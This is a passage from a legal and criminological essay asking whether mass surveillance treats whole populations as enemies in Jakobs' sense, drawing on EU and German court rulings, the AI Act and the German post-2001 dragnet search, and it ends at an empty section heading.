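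The rest of their argument is weaker. Jakobs reserves enemy status for people who have lastingly turned away from the law, which a peaceful protester has not done. The programs that Álvarez Antelo and Enríquez Sánchez name also do not rate whole populations. Precobs, for instance, forecasts burglaries by area, and the British program HART scored people the police had already arrested.

The shopkeeper who locked out a persistent thief can also illustrate the third step more fully. Suppose she installs a system that rates each customer at the door. She has no complaint against the others, and most still walk in as before, but now they get in because the system has passed them. Previously, she trusted people until they gave her a reason not to. Because the system rates customers by comparing them with one another, an honest nurse who shops at three in the morning in a large coat may get a poor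 score. To avoid attention, the nurse now has to resemble the majority as well as keep the law.

Singelnstein never mentions Jakobs, but he describes this shift in detail. He distinguishes five levels of abstraction, each further from the harm that the authorities are supposed to prevent. The first four come from the work of Bernd Belina, who studies the geography of crime control, and Singelnstein adds the fifth:

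1. A concrete harm or breach of a norm, such as a stabbing.
2. A danger, when someone is about to stab another person.
3. A dangerous individual, whom the police identify from risk factors and membership of groups before there is any concrete danger.
4. A dangerous place, where the police regard the location itself as a reason for checking people.
5. A social profile, which classifies people across society by characteristics that indicate at most an abstract risk.

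At the fifth level, the authorities deal with what Singelnstein calls "abstract outsiders". They treat a combination of characteristics, or simply being in the wrong place, as the problem itself, and no longer ask what somebody did or why. Citizens also find it harder to argue about the standards the authorities apply. They can read in the Criminal Code what counts as theft and campaign to change it, but it is much less clear why a risk factor counts against someone, or how it relates to any rule that person is supposed to follow.

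Böhm had found something similar in the *Gefährder*, the German police term for a person thought likely to commit a serious attack. She describes the *Gefährder* as a bundle of risk factors in which the individual disappears. These factors can include being a foreigner or a Muslim, and the state holds people responsible for them as well as for their actions. This departs sharply from Jakobs' theory, which does not justify treating people as dangerous solely because of their profiles.

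Jackson's student seminar paper, *Big Data und die Bestrafung „künftiger“ Täter*, draws on research showing that experts can never put anyone's risk of offending at zero. So when a forecasting system scores everybody, nobody is ever finally cleared, and whoever sets the threshold decides how many people count as risks.

Jackson also goes back to Jakobs' 1985 lecture, in which citizens have a private sphere free from control and enemies have none. The lecture supports the extension claim more directly than Jakobs' later theory does. If the state required software that reads every private message, it would enter that sphere without waiting for any outward act. In this one respect, it would treat everyone as Jakobs thought only enemies were treated. The argument is less convincing for bank transfers, because banks have always known about the transfers their customers make.

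### What a low score costs

Officials who rated everyone and did nothing with the results would be watching people but hardly treating them as enemies. Singelnstein distinguishes three kinds of consequence: the authorities may look more closely at the person or place, intervene immediately to stop the conduct, or sort people into classes with different access to services, places and other resources.

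Singelnstein's examples of sorting are the SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the Chinese social credit systems. A poor SCHUFA rating can cost someone a loan, and he says that people below a certain classification in China cannot book flights or train journeys. The Chinese example fits his theory less well than it seems, because those travel bans have mostly affected people whom courts blacklisted for failing to comply with a judgment. They were banned for a particular breach and not because of a social profile.

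The two examples also differ in what people lose. Nobody has a right to a loan, and a bank that refuses one has not questioned the applicant's standing as a citizen. But it is hard to lead an ordinary life without trains or a basic bank account. The fourth step is therefore most convincing where a score determines access to things that everybody else can take for granted.

An upload filter is a subtler case of immediate intervention. It blocks the upload instead of punishing the user for breaking copyright law. Singelnstein and others call this type of control an "impossibility structure". Zedner's objection about losing the chance to remain innocent applies more literally here than to a database search, because the user can no longer choose to obey the rule. In Jakobs' terms, the platform steers an individual's behaviour instead of addressing a person who can tell right from wrong.

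But a locked door does the same, and people do not usually feel that its owner has declared them enemies. It matters more whether people who are in the right can get past the obstacle. Suppose a filter blocks a teacher's lawful parody because it resembles a protected song. The block is a nuisance if she can have it lifted within an hour, but if nobody will tell her the reason for it or listen to her explanation, she is closer to the traveller on the secret list.

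### Would total detection be fairer?

Police and the public notice some offences and some offenders more readily than others, so criminal law has always reached only a selection of those who break it. Singelnstein gives three reasons why this unequal selection would continue under universal searches, although software that caught every offender would apparently end it. He does think that it may soon be possible to detect a large share of offences in some fields, such as tax crime and cybercrime.

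First, prosecutors still decide which detected offences to pursue, and they may continue to treat similar people differently. Second, developers train the software on what the police already know. If officers have mostly looked for drugs in poor districts, the software will learn to do the same. Third, someone has to choose what to search for, and that choice favours offences with recognisable patterns. A filter can find a copied film much more easily than an employer who cheats his staff. Selection therefore moves from the officer on the street to the people who write the rules and design the systems.

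Singelnstein then argues that the new methods make selection more unequal. As the authorities move further from a concrete harm, their criteria become vaguer and leave more room for prejudice and irrelevant considerations. He expects the authorities to select people by race, class and gender, and so to control and exclude the "usual suspects". The new methods would keep criminal law's worst feature, its unequal selection, without its openness, legal protection and rights for the accused.

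His three reasons are sound, and they show that searching everyone does not guarantee equal treatment. His claim that inequality grows is less well supported, because he argues for it in general terms and does not measure it. Automation could sometimes reduce inequality. A tax inspector who distrusts restaurant owners may audit them constantly, while a program that applies the same arithmetic to every return would leave the honest owners alone. The effect depends largely on what data the program uses and what it is designed to detect.

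If Singelnstein is right, though, the phrase "everyone is a suspect" is misleading, because the authorities would search everyone but still suspect some people much more than others.

### Can everyone be an enemy?

The claim that mass surveillance extends enemy criminal law to everyone has a logical problem if taken literally. For Jakobs, an enemy is someone the state excludes from the community of citizens in order to protect the rest. A state that treated its whole population as enemies would have no citizens left whose security could justify doing so. Hobbes imagined a war of everyone against everyone where no state exists, but Jakobs' concept of the enemy makes sense only where a legal order already works for most people.

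Several of the critics' own descriptions point to the same difficulty, because they still separate two groups, even if the border between them can move. Krasmann's account depends on a population that the state claims to protect. McCulloch and Pickering argue that counterterrorism redraws and strengthens the imagined border between the community and those it wants protection from. Böhm writes that *anyone* can fall into the preventive net, which does not mean that everyone is in it. She also contrasts the *Gefährder* with a definite enemy and calls him a "diffuse opponent".

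A defender of the literal claim might answer that enemy treatment comes in degrees. Because Jakobs' two kinds of criminal law are ideal types, a state can treat all its citizens as enemies in one respect, such as by reading their messages, and as persons in every other. This answer is consistent, but it makes the claim much less alarming, because enemy treatment in this sense already includes taking a compulsory blood sample from a drunk driver.

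Some governments do treat an entire population as hostile. An occupying army, for example, may regard every inhabitant of a town as a potential attacker. But the soldiers act on behalf of their own community, usually in another country. A bank's monitoring program does not divide people this way, since it also checks the payments of ministers, police officers and the bank's own directors.

### Standing that depends on the next check

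The claim is more plausible if it concerns people whose standing is provisional. Unlike an actual enemy, who has already lost some of his protection, such a person still has all her rights, but she keeps them only as long as each new check finds nothing against her. Everyone can be in this position at once because it does not require the state to exclude anybody.

Continuous data checks would put citizens in a position similar to that of an employee on permanent probation. She earns the same salary as her colleagues and may never lose her job, but her employer can dismiss her without the reasons he would need to dismiss them. The British plan for probationary citizenship would have put migrants in a comparable position for up to eight years, but the probation created by continuous data checks would have no end date.

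Kant's footnote in *Perpetual Peace* suggests why this would be a serious change. He let people demand security from a neighbour who had done them no harm only if they shared no law with him. A state that required all its citizens to keep showing through their data that they were harmless would be treating them as if they shared no law with it.

The claim that surveillance makes everyone's standing provisional describes something new only if the checks recur without anything prompting them, and a bad result is enough to make someone treat a person worse before she has had a real chance to respond. Everyone's standing is already provisional in that the police can arrest any of us tomorrow if they find enough evidence, but then something has happened that points to the person, and she can answer it.

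Existing practices meet these conditions to very different degrees. At a roadside alcohol check, a sober driver clears herself within a minute. The woman who sends 900 euros to her cousin is in a weaker position because a high score can delay her transfer, and she may never learn why. But an employee looks at the case first, and a short delay barely affects her rights. A system that scored all travellers and secretly barred those with the worst scores from flying would meet the conditions fully. The extension claim can therefore be true of some systems and false of others, even if they search the same number of people.

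The provisional version of the claim is also compatible with Singelnstein's unequal selection. Two neighbours with the same provisional standing may go through the same checks for years. One never notices them, while the other, who was born abroad and often sends money to relatives, has to explain himself every few months. How often a system flags such a man by mistake depends partly on how rare the people it is looking for are.

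The man who sends money abroad is in one respect worse off than the enemy Jakobs describes. According to Schick, an enemy can become a citizen again by credibly assuring the state that he will obey the law. This man has never broken the law, so he has nothing to renounce, and even if he satisfies the bank today, his next payment will start the calculation again.

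## The case that checking everyone accuses no one, and the limits courts have set

Defenders of mass surveillance argue that a check that covers everyone accuses no one. They draw on experiences like walking through an airport metal detector, which most people do without feeling accused of planning to hijack the plane. On this view, a man who keeps having to explain his payments abroad should object to the profile that singles him out, not to the checking of everyone's payments.

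### Airport screening and stigma

The philosopher Katerina Hadjimatheou develops this argument in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*. She calls surveillance untargeted if it covers everyone in a particular place or everyone who takes part in a particular activity. At the opposite extreme, police watch one person because evidence connects him with a particular offence. Profiling, in which officials pick out people who share certain traits, lies in between.

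In her account, surveillance stigmatises people when it marks them out as likely rule-breakers. A scanner that every passenger walks through marks out nobody, but if guards pull a man from the queue, everyone behind him can see that they think something is wrong. The damage depends on who is watching and on the suspected offence, since being suspected of cheating at cards is less humiliating than being suspected of abusing children.

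Targeted checks could also be more intrusive than checking everyone. To search only suspicious passengers, security staff would first have to find out a lot about each traveller's life, whereas an X-ray shows them only the contents of a bag. Hadjimatheou thinks profiling carries the greatest risk of discrimination, because it often relies on broad generalisations about who is dangerous.

Critics might object that the authorities already express suspicion when they choose which activity to monitor. Hadjimatheou replies that speed cameras watch drivers because only drivers can break a speed limit. Her reply works only if the check enforces the rules of the activity being monitored. If the tax authorities watched the owners of certain cars to catch tax evaders, she says, they would be singling those owners out.

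This condition matters for searches of data. A bank that checks payments for money laundering is enforcing a rule of banking, but a police force that searches everyone's records for future offenders is enforcing the whole criminal law, which anybody can break anywhere. Hadjimatheou herself thinks untargeted surveillance is a poor way to enforce the criminal law as a whole, because to be effective it would have to be as pervasive as the surveillance in George Orwell's *1984*.

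Airports differ from databases in other ways too. Passengers know about the scanner, can leave embarrassing things at home and are usually cleared within a minute, and most could choose not to fly. Hadjimatheou counts the openness of universal checks among the reasons they tend to be mild, but people rarely know when the police search a database. Her argument supports open checks at the entrance to a risky activity but gives little support to covert searches of the records people leave behind in ordinary life.

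### Vigilance and distrust

The criminologist Clive Norris told a House of Lords inquiry that constant data collection promotes the view that citizens cannot be trusted. Antony Duff, whose account of punishment resembles Jakobs', gives a philosophical reason for this worry. He thinks we should presume that other people will keep obeying the law, because otherwise we fail to treat them as agents who can act on good reasons. In Jakobs' terms, we would be treating them as mere individuals rather than as persons.

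Hadjimatheou (2016), in *Surveillance Technologies, Wrongful Criminalisation, and the Presumption of Innocence*, replies that people can withhold trust without distrusting anyone. She takes the term "vigilance" from the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, who uses it for prudently seeking assurances before there is a basis for trust. A mother who asks a new babysitter for references is being vigilant, and the babysitter has no reason to feel accused. Hadjimatheou argues that a state which presumed everyone guilty would watch people as guards watch prisoners. Liberal democracies correctly assume only that somebody will commit crimes.

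This argument answers Norris well but the extension claim less well. Jakobs also says that people owe others assurance, so calling the checks vigilance does not distance them from his theory. Vigilance also makes most sense at the start of a relationship, whereas under continuous data checks citizens must keep showing that they can be trusted.

Hadjimatheou also doubts that a state can treat everyone as a criminal, because criminals by definition depart from what most people do. When authoritarian states watch everybody to find dissenters, she thinks they imply that people are "enemies of the state rather than criminals". In this brief remark, she concedes that a state can use surveillance to treat people as enemies without accusing them of a crime. Showing that universal checks accuse no one therefore does not by itself refute the extension claim.

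### Records that nobody reads

In 2005 the American judge Richard Posner defended the automated sifting of communications, arguing that a computer is not sentient. If the program discards everything except a few suspicious messages, no official reads the rest. Hadjimatheou similarly argues that street cameras intrude far less on people if the operators delete the footage without watching it.

The argument depends on the records being deleted. Hadjimatheou accepts that authorities often store records in large databases only to examine them later. She also warns of mission creep, in which officials use data for unapproved purposes, and mentions concerns that British police used number-plate data to identify people near protests. Even a program that deletes records at once has checked each person first, and the police leave that person alone only because of the result. German courts took a decade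 to settle whether the check alone interferes with a person's rights.

### Protecting victims and clearing suspects

States have a duty to protect people from crime, and people can die if the police fail to connect the information they have. The National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi group, murdered ten people in Germany between 2000 and 2007, nine of them from immigrant families. The authorities discovered the group only in 2011. When the state of Hesse gave its police a legal basis for data-analysis software in 2018, the draft law cited the poor flow of information in that case, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment *Automated data analysis* (2023).

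That is a serious reason for linking police records. But investigators in the case had also spent years suspecting the victims' relatives, and software would not necessarily have corrected that mistake. It might have found more connections between the relatives and crime.

Critics also object that mass searches catch very few offenders. Hadjimatheou answers that a metal detector that finds no guns may be deterring people from bringing them. She makes an exception for street cameras and large databases. Their purpose is often to identify offenders, so it is fair to judge them by how many they correctly identify. Deterrence alone is therefore not enough to defend a database that finds almost nobody.

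Surveillance can also protect innocent people. Camera footage may show that a suspect was somewhere else, but Hadjimatheou reports that operators in Britain delete most of it within three weeks, sometimes before anyone asks for it. False confessions contributed to one in four of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. Suspects might resist the pressure to confess if they knew that records could clear them. Hadjimatheou admits that this is speculative, since she knew of no published study of how often surveillance data rule out suspects.

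A government cannot defend a database by citing both this benefit and the argument about unread records, because the benefit depends on keeping the data and the argument depends on deleting it.

### Keeping data in case of future guilt

Some legal scholars argue that the presumption of innocence should apply long before trial. Blount, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, compares police risk assessments with traditional investigations, to which the presumption already applies. Sommerer worries that risk prediction shifts the law's focus from defined criminal acts to behaviour and attitudes. In the subtitle of *The changing nature of the presumption of innocence in today's surveillance societies* (2013), Galetta presents lawmakers with a choice between rewriting human rights and regulating the technology.

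In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights heard a complaint from two people whose fingerprints and DNA the British police had kept. One, arrested at 11, had been acquitted, and prosecutors had dropped the case against the other. The judges accepted that keeping the data was not the same as voicing a suspicion. But the police were keeping it indefinitely, as they did with data from convicted offenders, and the judges thought this strengthened the applicants' sense that the state was not treating them as innocent. The court found a violation of their right to private life.

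Hadjimatheou warns against stretching the presumption of innocence to cover everything critics dislike about surveillance. A moderate gain in security may justify more cameras, but if the same principle governs both cameras and trials, people may think such a gain also justifies more wrongful convictions. She would apply the presumption only where officials, without proper grounds, treat someone as especially prone to crime or already involved in it.

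On her reading, a telephone company that stores everyone's call records does not infringe the presumption of innocence, because it treats nobody as especially likely to offend. The objection is much stronger against a police database that keeps records of acquitted people alongside those of convicted people. Storing everyone's call records still affects their privacy, and the EU's highest court has judged the practice mainly on that basis.

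### Data retention before the EU Court of Justice

A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of who their customers contacted, when and from where, but not what they said, for between six months and two years. The campaign group Digital Rights Ireland and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the national laws that carried out the directive.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But the directive covered practically the whole European population, including people whose conduct didn't have even a remote link to serious crime. It also didn't clearly limit which officials could see the records, or require a court or other independent body to approve access first. The judges thought people were likely to feel that their private lives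 were under constant surveillance.

Two years later, in *Tele2 Sverige*, the court applied the same reasoning to national laws. It held that a government could order companies to keep the records of particular groups or areas to fight serious crime, but not the records of everyone.

The court has since relaxed its position in stages. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed a government facing a serious threat to national security to have everyone's records stored for a limited time and to run automated analysis on them, subject to independent review. It also let governments have everyone's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, stored to fight serious crime. In 2024 it extended this to ordinary offences such as illegal file sharing, as long as the authorities could not use the addresses to draw precise conclusions about someone's private life.

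Governments still lose some of these cases. In 2022 the court rejected a German law that required companies to keep call records for ten weeks and location data for four. The German coalition that took office in 2025 planned a narrower duty to store IP addresses for three months.

In 2014 the judges objected that the directive covered people with no connection to crime. The later rulings allow governments to make companies store these people's data if the threat is grave enough or the data reveal little. The rulings limit how much a government can learn and for how long, but they no longer always require a link between the person and an offence.

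### A scan that finds nothing

A man with homes in Bavaria and Austria asked the courts to stop the Bavarian police from scanning his number plate. Police cameras secretly recorded passing plates, along with the place, time and direction of travel, and software compared the plates with a list from police records. The system immediately deleted any plate that didn't match. When it found a match, an officer checked the image and deleted the record if the match was wrong.

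In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court held that neither a scan without a match nor a mistaken match interfered with the man's rights. The Federal Constitutional Court had taken the same view of scans without a match in *Automatisierte Erfassung von Kraftfahrzeugkennzeichen* (2008).

The Constitutional Court changed its position in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018). The judges reasoned that the police scan innocent drivers deliberately, because the search works only if it covers everyone who passes. Drivers may continue unhindered only if the records contain nothing against them, and this condition itself affects their freedom, even if they never notice it. In a free society, people may move about "without having to prove their integrity as law-abiding citizens".

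This reasoning depends on what the police want from the data, not on whether a person reads them, so it contradicts Posner's argument. It also conflicts with Jakobs' idea that people owe others reasons to trust them.

The judges distinguished these scans from speed cameras, which photograph only cars that are speeding and so record no personal data about other drivers. They also accepted that the police may sometimes check people without specific grounds if those people are doing something risky for which they bear a special responsibility. Scanning plates to find uninsured cars might qualify. Hadjimatheou makes nearly the same distinction between enforcing the rules of an activity and enforcing the criminal law in general.

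For other searches, the police need grounds that someone can review afterwards. Checking people on pure speculation, at any time and place, is incompatible with the rule of law. Yet the judges upheld most of the Bavarian rules, partly because instant deletion made the interference less serious. The police could still use scanners at checkpoints set up to meet a specific danger, and for random searches with a clear connection to the border. The legislature had until the end of 2019 to limit scans to sufficiently important purposes and require the police to document their reasons. *Zwischen modernem Sicherheitsrecht und klassischem Polizeirecht* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) observed that the court had corrected its doctrine but that the consequences changed little.

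### Searching the police's own records

In 2017 Hesse bought Palantir's program Gotham and named its version hessenDATA. The program linked three police databases and drew on telephone records, internal police messages and the contents of seized phones. Officers could use it to find connections between people, places and events that they would otherwise have had to work out by hand. Suppose a woman reports a stolen bicycle and leaves her phone number. If a burglar once rang that number about a sofa she was selling, the program may connect her with him.

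About 2,100 people had access to hessenDATA, and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these they were trying to prevent possible future offences, and in the rest to avert a danger. Tobias Singelnstein, the criminologist who described the move towards prediction, represented the people who challenged the Hesse law. Others challenged a similar law in Hamburg, which the Hamburg police had not yet used.

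The Constitutional Court decided both cases in 2023. It held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software processes. Police have always reread old files, but the work involved used to limit what they could discover. Software removes that limit and can create new suspicions or something close to a full profile of a person. The court therefore made the legal requirements depend on how intrusive the analysis is.

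| How intrusive the analysis is | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious, for example with almost unlimited data and methods | An identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious, because the law narrows the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or the protection of something especially important |
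| Slight, because officers could realistically have learned as much by hand, or because the software identifies only dangerous places | Possibly no more than respect for the purposes for which the police collected the data |

Establishing an identifiable danger requires specific facts, not just general experience. The facts must show what kind of incident might happen and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. They must also point to particular people, and the police must know at least enough about those people to focus on them.

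If a legislature wants the police to search before such a danger exists, it has to make the analysis less intrusive. It can exclude certain sources, allow only data about suspects and their close contacts, or limit officers to specific search terms. It must expressly rule out self-learning systems, whose results may be impossible to scrutinise. The judges considered software that rates how dangerous a person is especially intrusive. They also ruled that police may never run a preventive analysis of personal data without any grounds.

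Neither law contained enough of these limits. The court struck down Hamburg's power to search for possible future offences and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to replace its own. It left the powers to avert a danger in place and did not examine whether people affected by an analysis had adequate legal protection, because the complainants had not properly raised that point.

### German police laws since 2023

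The judgment prompted the federal government and many states, not only the two that had lost in court, to begin drafting legislation for powers to analyse police data, as Bäuerle (2026) describes in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*. Bäuerle notes that in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the security authorities' use of information, the court had likewise called for corrections without rejecting the instrument under review outright.

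Critics say legislators have fixed the laws poorly. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators make so little use of the limits the court set out for them. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, says Hesse's revised law still does not make clear which data and methods the police may use or what results the system may produce. In July 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a civil liberties group, filed a constitutional complaint against Bavaria's law, which it says hardly restricts the data. By September 2026, complaints against two of the new laws were pending.

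Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to an earlier step, when the police combine data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders in one permanent pool before any officer runs a search. Botta regards this as a serious interference in itself and considers the laws unconstitutional because they set neither time limits nor thresholds for storage. This is a more precise form of the argument about future guilt, and it applies well to the woman with the stolen bicycle, who gave the police her number so that they could find a thief. They keep it in case it helps them with something else.

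Federal bills would give the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police similar software. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, warns that officers looking for specific information could end up searching far more data than necessary, and that the bills do nothing to prevent this. The Bundestag press notice *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (20 October 2026) still described these powers as planned.

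Parliament has moved faster on other powers. A separate reform of the Federal Police Act covers real-time biometric matching, checks without specific grounds and the use of AI (taz, *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*, 2026). A first vote in July went wrong, but by 25 September the bill had the absolute majority it needed (Pforzheimer Zeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026). In November the Bundestag also passed new AI powers for the intelligence services. Buchheim and Harnisch (2026), in *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, accuse legislators of using urgency as a "magic formula" to escape established legal requirements.

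In their paper on Gotham, *Palantir als Türöffner für die Dystopie*, Singelnstein and Dankenbring (2026) repeat Singelnstein's warning that police control is starting ever earlier, before there is any concrete danger. The new laws support their claim about this trend, but letting police link their files is still far from giving every citizen a score.

### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiles

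Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. Its preamble cites the presumption of innocence and says that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. It gives nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics that are not enough by themselves.

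The word "solely" leaves many uses of AI outside the ban. Police may use AI to help an officer assess whether someone is involved in a crime if objective facts already link that person to it. They can generally forecast burglaries by neighbourhood, and customs officers can predict where smugglers have hidden drugs. The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. A program that combines a profile with someone's criminal record is harder to classify, because it does not rely on the profile alone.

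Many permitted police systems count as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Pfeffer (2026) writes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that German police analysis tools regularly fall into this class. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal left the ban on crime prediction unchanged.

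The ban rules out the clearest case of what Singelnstein calls control by social profile. But it concerns how a system reaches its prediction, so it does not stop the police from searching everyone's records for facts about each person.

### Scanning private messages

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against online child sexual abuse, which critics call "chat control". It would have let authorities order a messaging company to scan all its users' messages, including encrypted ones. To scan encrypted messages, the company's software would have to check each one on the sender's phone before encrypting it.

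Supporters rely on two of the arguments above: that the state owes protection to children who cannot protect themselves, and that no human would see a message unless the software flagged it. The second argument is strongest for known images, which the software can compare with a list. But the proposal also covered new images and attempts by adults to groom children. No such list exists for these, so the software has to detect them from patterns, and it could flag a father's holiday photograph or a teenager's flirtation.

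The airport comparison also fits poorly. Airport security screens people before an activity with particular dangers, while people use messages for nearly everything, including talking to their doctors and lawyers.

In November 2023 the European Parliament took the position that scanning should require a judge's order, limited to people or groups under reasonable suspicion, and that encrypted messages should be exempt. Two years later, the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their own position. Instead, they wanted a permanent version of the temporary exemption from EU privacy rules that let companies scan voluntarily. Parliament and the governments still had to agree on a common text. When a company chooses to scan, its users have no more choice than they would under an order, unless they change provider.

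### Do the limits answer the extension claim?

The rulings are good evidence against the claim that mass surveillance already treats whole populations as enemies. A man complained about a scan he would probably never have noticed, and Germany's highest court agreed that it interfered with his rights, whereas Jakobs' enemy has no such claim against the state. The German judges also held that the police always need some grounds before they analyse personal data to prevent crime, however afraid the public is.

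The weaker version of the claim, that constant checks make everyone's standing provisional, holds up much better. The courts mostly regulate when a search may begin and what it may reveal. Once the police in Hesse have identified a danger, their software may still search records about people who have nothing to do with it. Apart from requiring some grounds, the courts make nearly every threshold depend on how serious the danger is. Asholt's objection that Jakobs' limits weaken as people become more afraid therefore applies partly to the courts too. Data retention is the clearest example, since the EU judges first rejected storing everyone's records and then allowed it for threats to national security.

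These limits are also difficult to enforce. The Constitutional Court observed in 2023 that people usually do not know that the police have analysed their data, so administrative courts can rarely correct how the police apply the law. It therefore required published criteria, written reasons and checks by data protection officers. These safeguards may work well, but they rely on officials supervising other officials. Unlike an accused person, someone whose data has been analysed can seldom learn what they are suspected of and try to dispel the suspicion.

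The rules regulate the practice that the extension claim describes, and in Germany they are stricter than Jakobs' theory would require. But they still allow the state to check people when nothing points to them. A Bavarian driver has a right not to have to prove that she is law-abiding, yet the police may scan her number plate if they have a good enough reason, and she will probably never find out what that reason was.

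## What searches of whole populations find: the German dragnet after 2001 and air passenger data

The courts' limits don't settle whether searching a whole population can tell enemies from citizens. Even if police have good grounds and accurate software, and nobody involved is careless or prejudiced, a search of millions of people for a very rare kind of offender will mostly flag innocent people, because they far outnumber the offenders.

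### Why most flags are wrong when offenders are rare

Three numbers determine how many flags are correct. The base rate is the share of the searched population who really are offenders. The detection rate is the share of offenders whom the search flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent people whom it flags. Multiplying the base rate by the detection rate gives the correct flags as a share of the population. Multiplying the share of innocent people by the false-alarm rate gives the false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is therefore:

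(base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are planning serious violence, a base rate of 0.01%. Software that flags 90% of them and 1% of everybody else will flag 900 of the planners and 99,990 other people. The police now have 100,890 names, and only 0.9% of them belong to people planning violence. A person on this list is about 89 times as likely to be an offender as someone picked at random, which explains why the police might want the list, but is still almost certainly innocent.

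People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. They hear that the software clears 99% of innocent people and conclude that anyone it flags is 99% likely to be guilty.

| Change to the example | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% (1 in 112) |
| 100 offenders instead of 1,000 | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% (1 in 1,112) |
| Software detects every offender | 1,000 | 99,990 | 1% (1 in 101) |
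| False-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% (1 in 12) |
| Second, independent check of everyone flagged, as good as the first | 810 | 1,000 | 45% (nearly 1 in 2) |

Detecting every offender hardly raises the share of flags that are correct, because the false alarms come from the innocent majority. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 innocent people.

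A second check helps most in this example, but the two checks together miss 190 offenders instead of 100. The result also depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If the software flags an innocent man because he paid cash for a one-way ticket, an official who also finds that suspicious will repeat the error. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 20,000 innocent people would remain on the list, and only 4% of the flags would be correct.

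Standard measures of accuracy can hide the problem. One of the most common, the AUC, is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen offender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-offender. In a master's thesis on crime forecasting, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikatoren im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation*, Krafft (2017) compared the AUC with the share of correct flags. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two could differ by up to 0.75. For COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, they differed by up to 0.48.

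Experts who assess people one by one face the same difficulty. Krafft recounts an unintended experiment in 1966, when New York State had to release Johnnie Baxstrom and 967 other people it considered dangerous from secure confinement. Over four years, 14.2% of them offended again, and about 2.5% committed serious violent offences. The state had been confining about 39 people who did not commit a serious violent offence for each one who did, not counting undiscovered crimes. Officials had already singled these people out, and a search of the general population starts from a far lower base rate.

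### The search for sleepers

In a dragnet search (*Rasterfahndung*), the police obtain records from other organisations and use a computer to pick out everyone with certain characteristics. German police developed the method in the 1970s. The Federal Criminal Police Office says the method led to the discovery of a Red Army Faction hideout in Frankfurt and the arrest of a member there, but that terrorists adapted once they learned of it.

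After the attacks of 11 September 2001, investigators discovered that several of the attackers had lived in Germany. Police in every German state then searched for "sleepers", people who were ready to commit terrorist attacks but lived lawfully and as inconspicuously as possible. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006*, the police looked for men aged 18 to 40 who were Muslims and current or former students. The men also had to come, by birth or nationality, from a listed country with a mostly Muslim population.

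On 2 October 2001, a Düsseldorf court approved the search in North Rhine-Westphalia and ordered the state's registration offices, its universities and the national register of foreigners to hand over data on men born between October 1960 and October 1983. The registration offices had to include each man's religion, marital status and children, and the universities had to include his field of study. Three days later, a courier took the first matches to the Federal Criminal Police Office.

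Readers can follow the search in that state stage by stage in the full German text of the order (BVerfG, 2006).

| Stage in North Rhine-Westphalia | Number |
|---|---|
| Records the authorities handed over | 5,233,721 |
| Records that matched the criteria | 11,004 |
| Records left in the national database after corrections | 9,982 |
| Confirmed matches with other files | 816 |
| Cases the police examined more closely | 72 |
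| People against whom the police took further measures | 8 |
| Criminal proceedings that resulted from those measures | 0 |

The police found that 1,187 of the 11,004 records, more than a tenth, should not have been included. Some belonged to women, and others to Christians or to people whose religion was unknown. The police later added 165 students who lived in one state and studied in another.

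Nationwide, the states sent 31,988 records to the Federal Criminal Police Office, which compared them with files on an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people, such as those with pilot's licences and those who needed security clearance to work with nuclear material. Two matching details, such as a name and a country of birth, were enough for a hit, so officers in Düsseldorf had to compare the records on screen to check whether they concerned the same person. Even a confirmed match might show only that a Muslim student had a pilot's licence.

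As far as the judges could tell, the search did not uncover any sleepers in Germany, and no prosecutor used its results to charge anyone as a terrorist. The Federal Criminal Police Office replied that it had never expected to identify many attackers, and that the chance of stopping even one serious attack justified the effort. It did not claim to have identified a potential terrorist, but it said the search had produced useful leads, contributed to several investigations and found people who belonged to "the Islamist scene". Some of those cases went to the intelligence services.

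The figures don't show whether Germany had no sleepers to find or the search missed them. But even if ten of the 11,004 matching records in North Rhine-Westphalia had belonged to sleepers, more than 99.9% would have belonged to other people. The police identified traits the attackers shared and then searched for everyone who had them. Most known attackers were Muslim students, but that is almost no evidence of how many Muslim students are attackers.

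### Why a general threat was not enough

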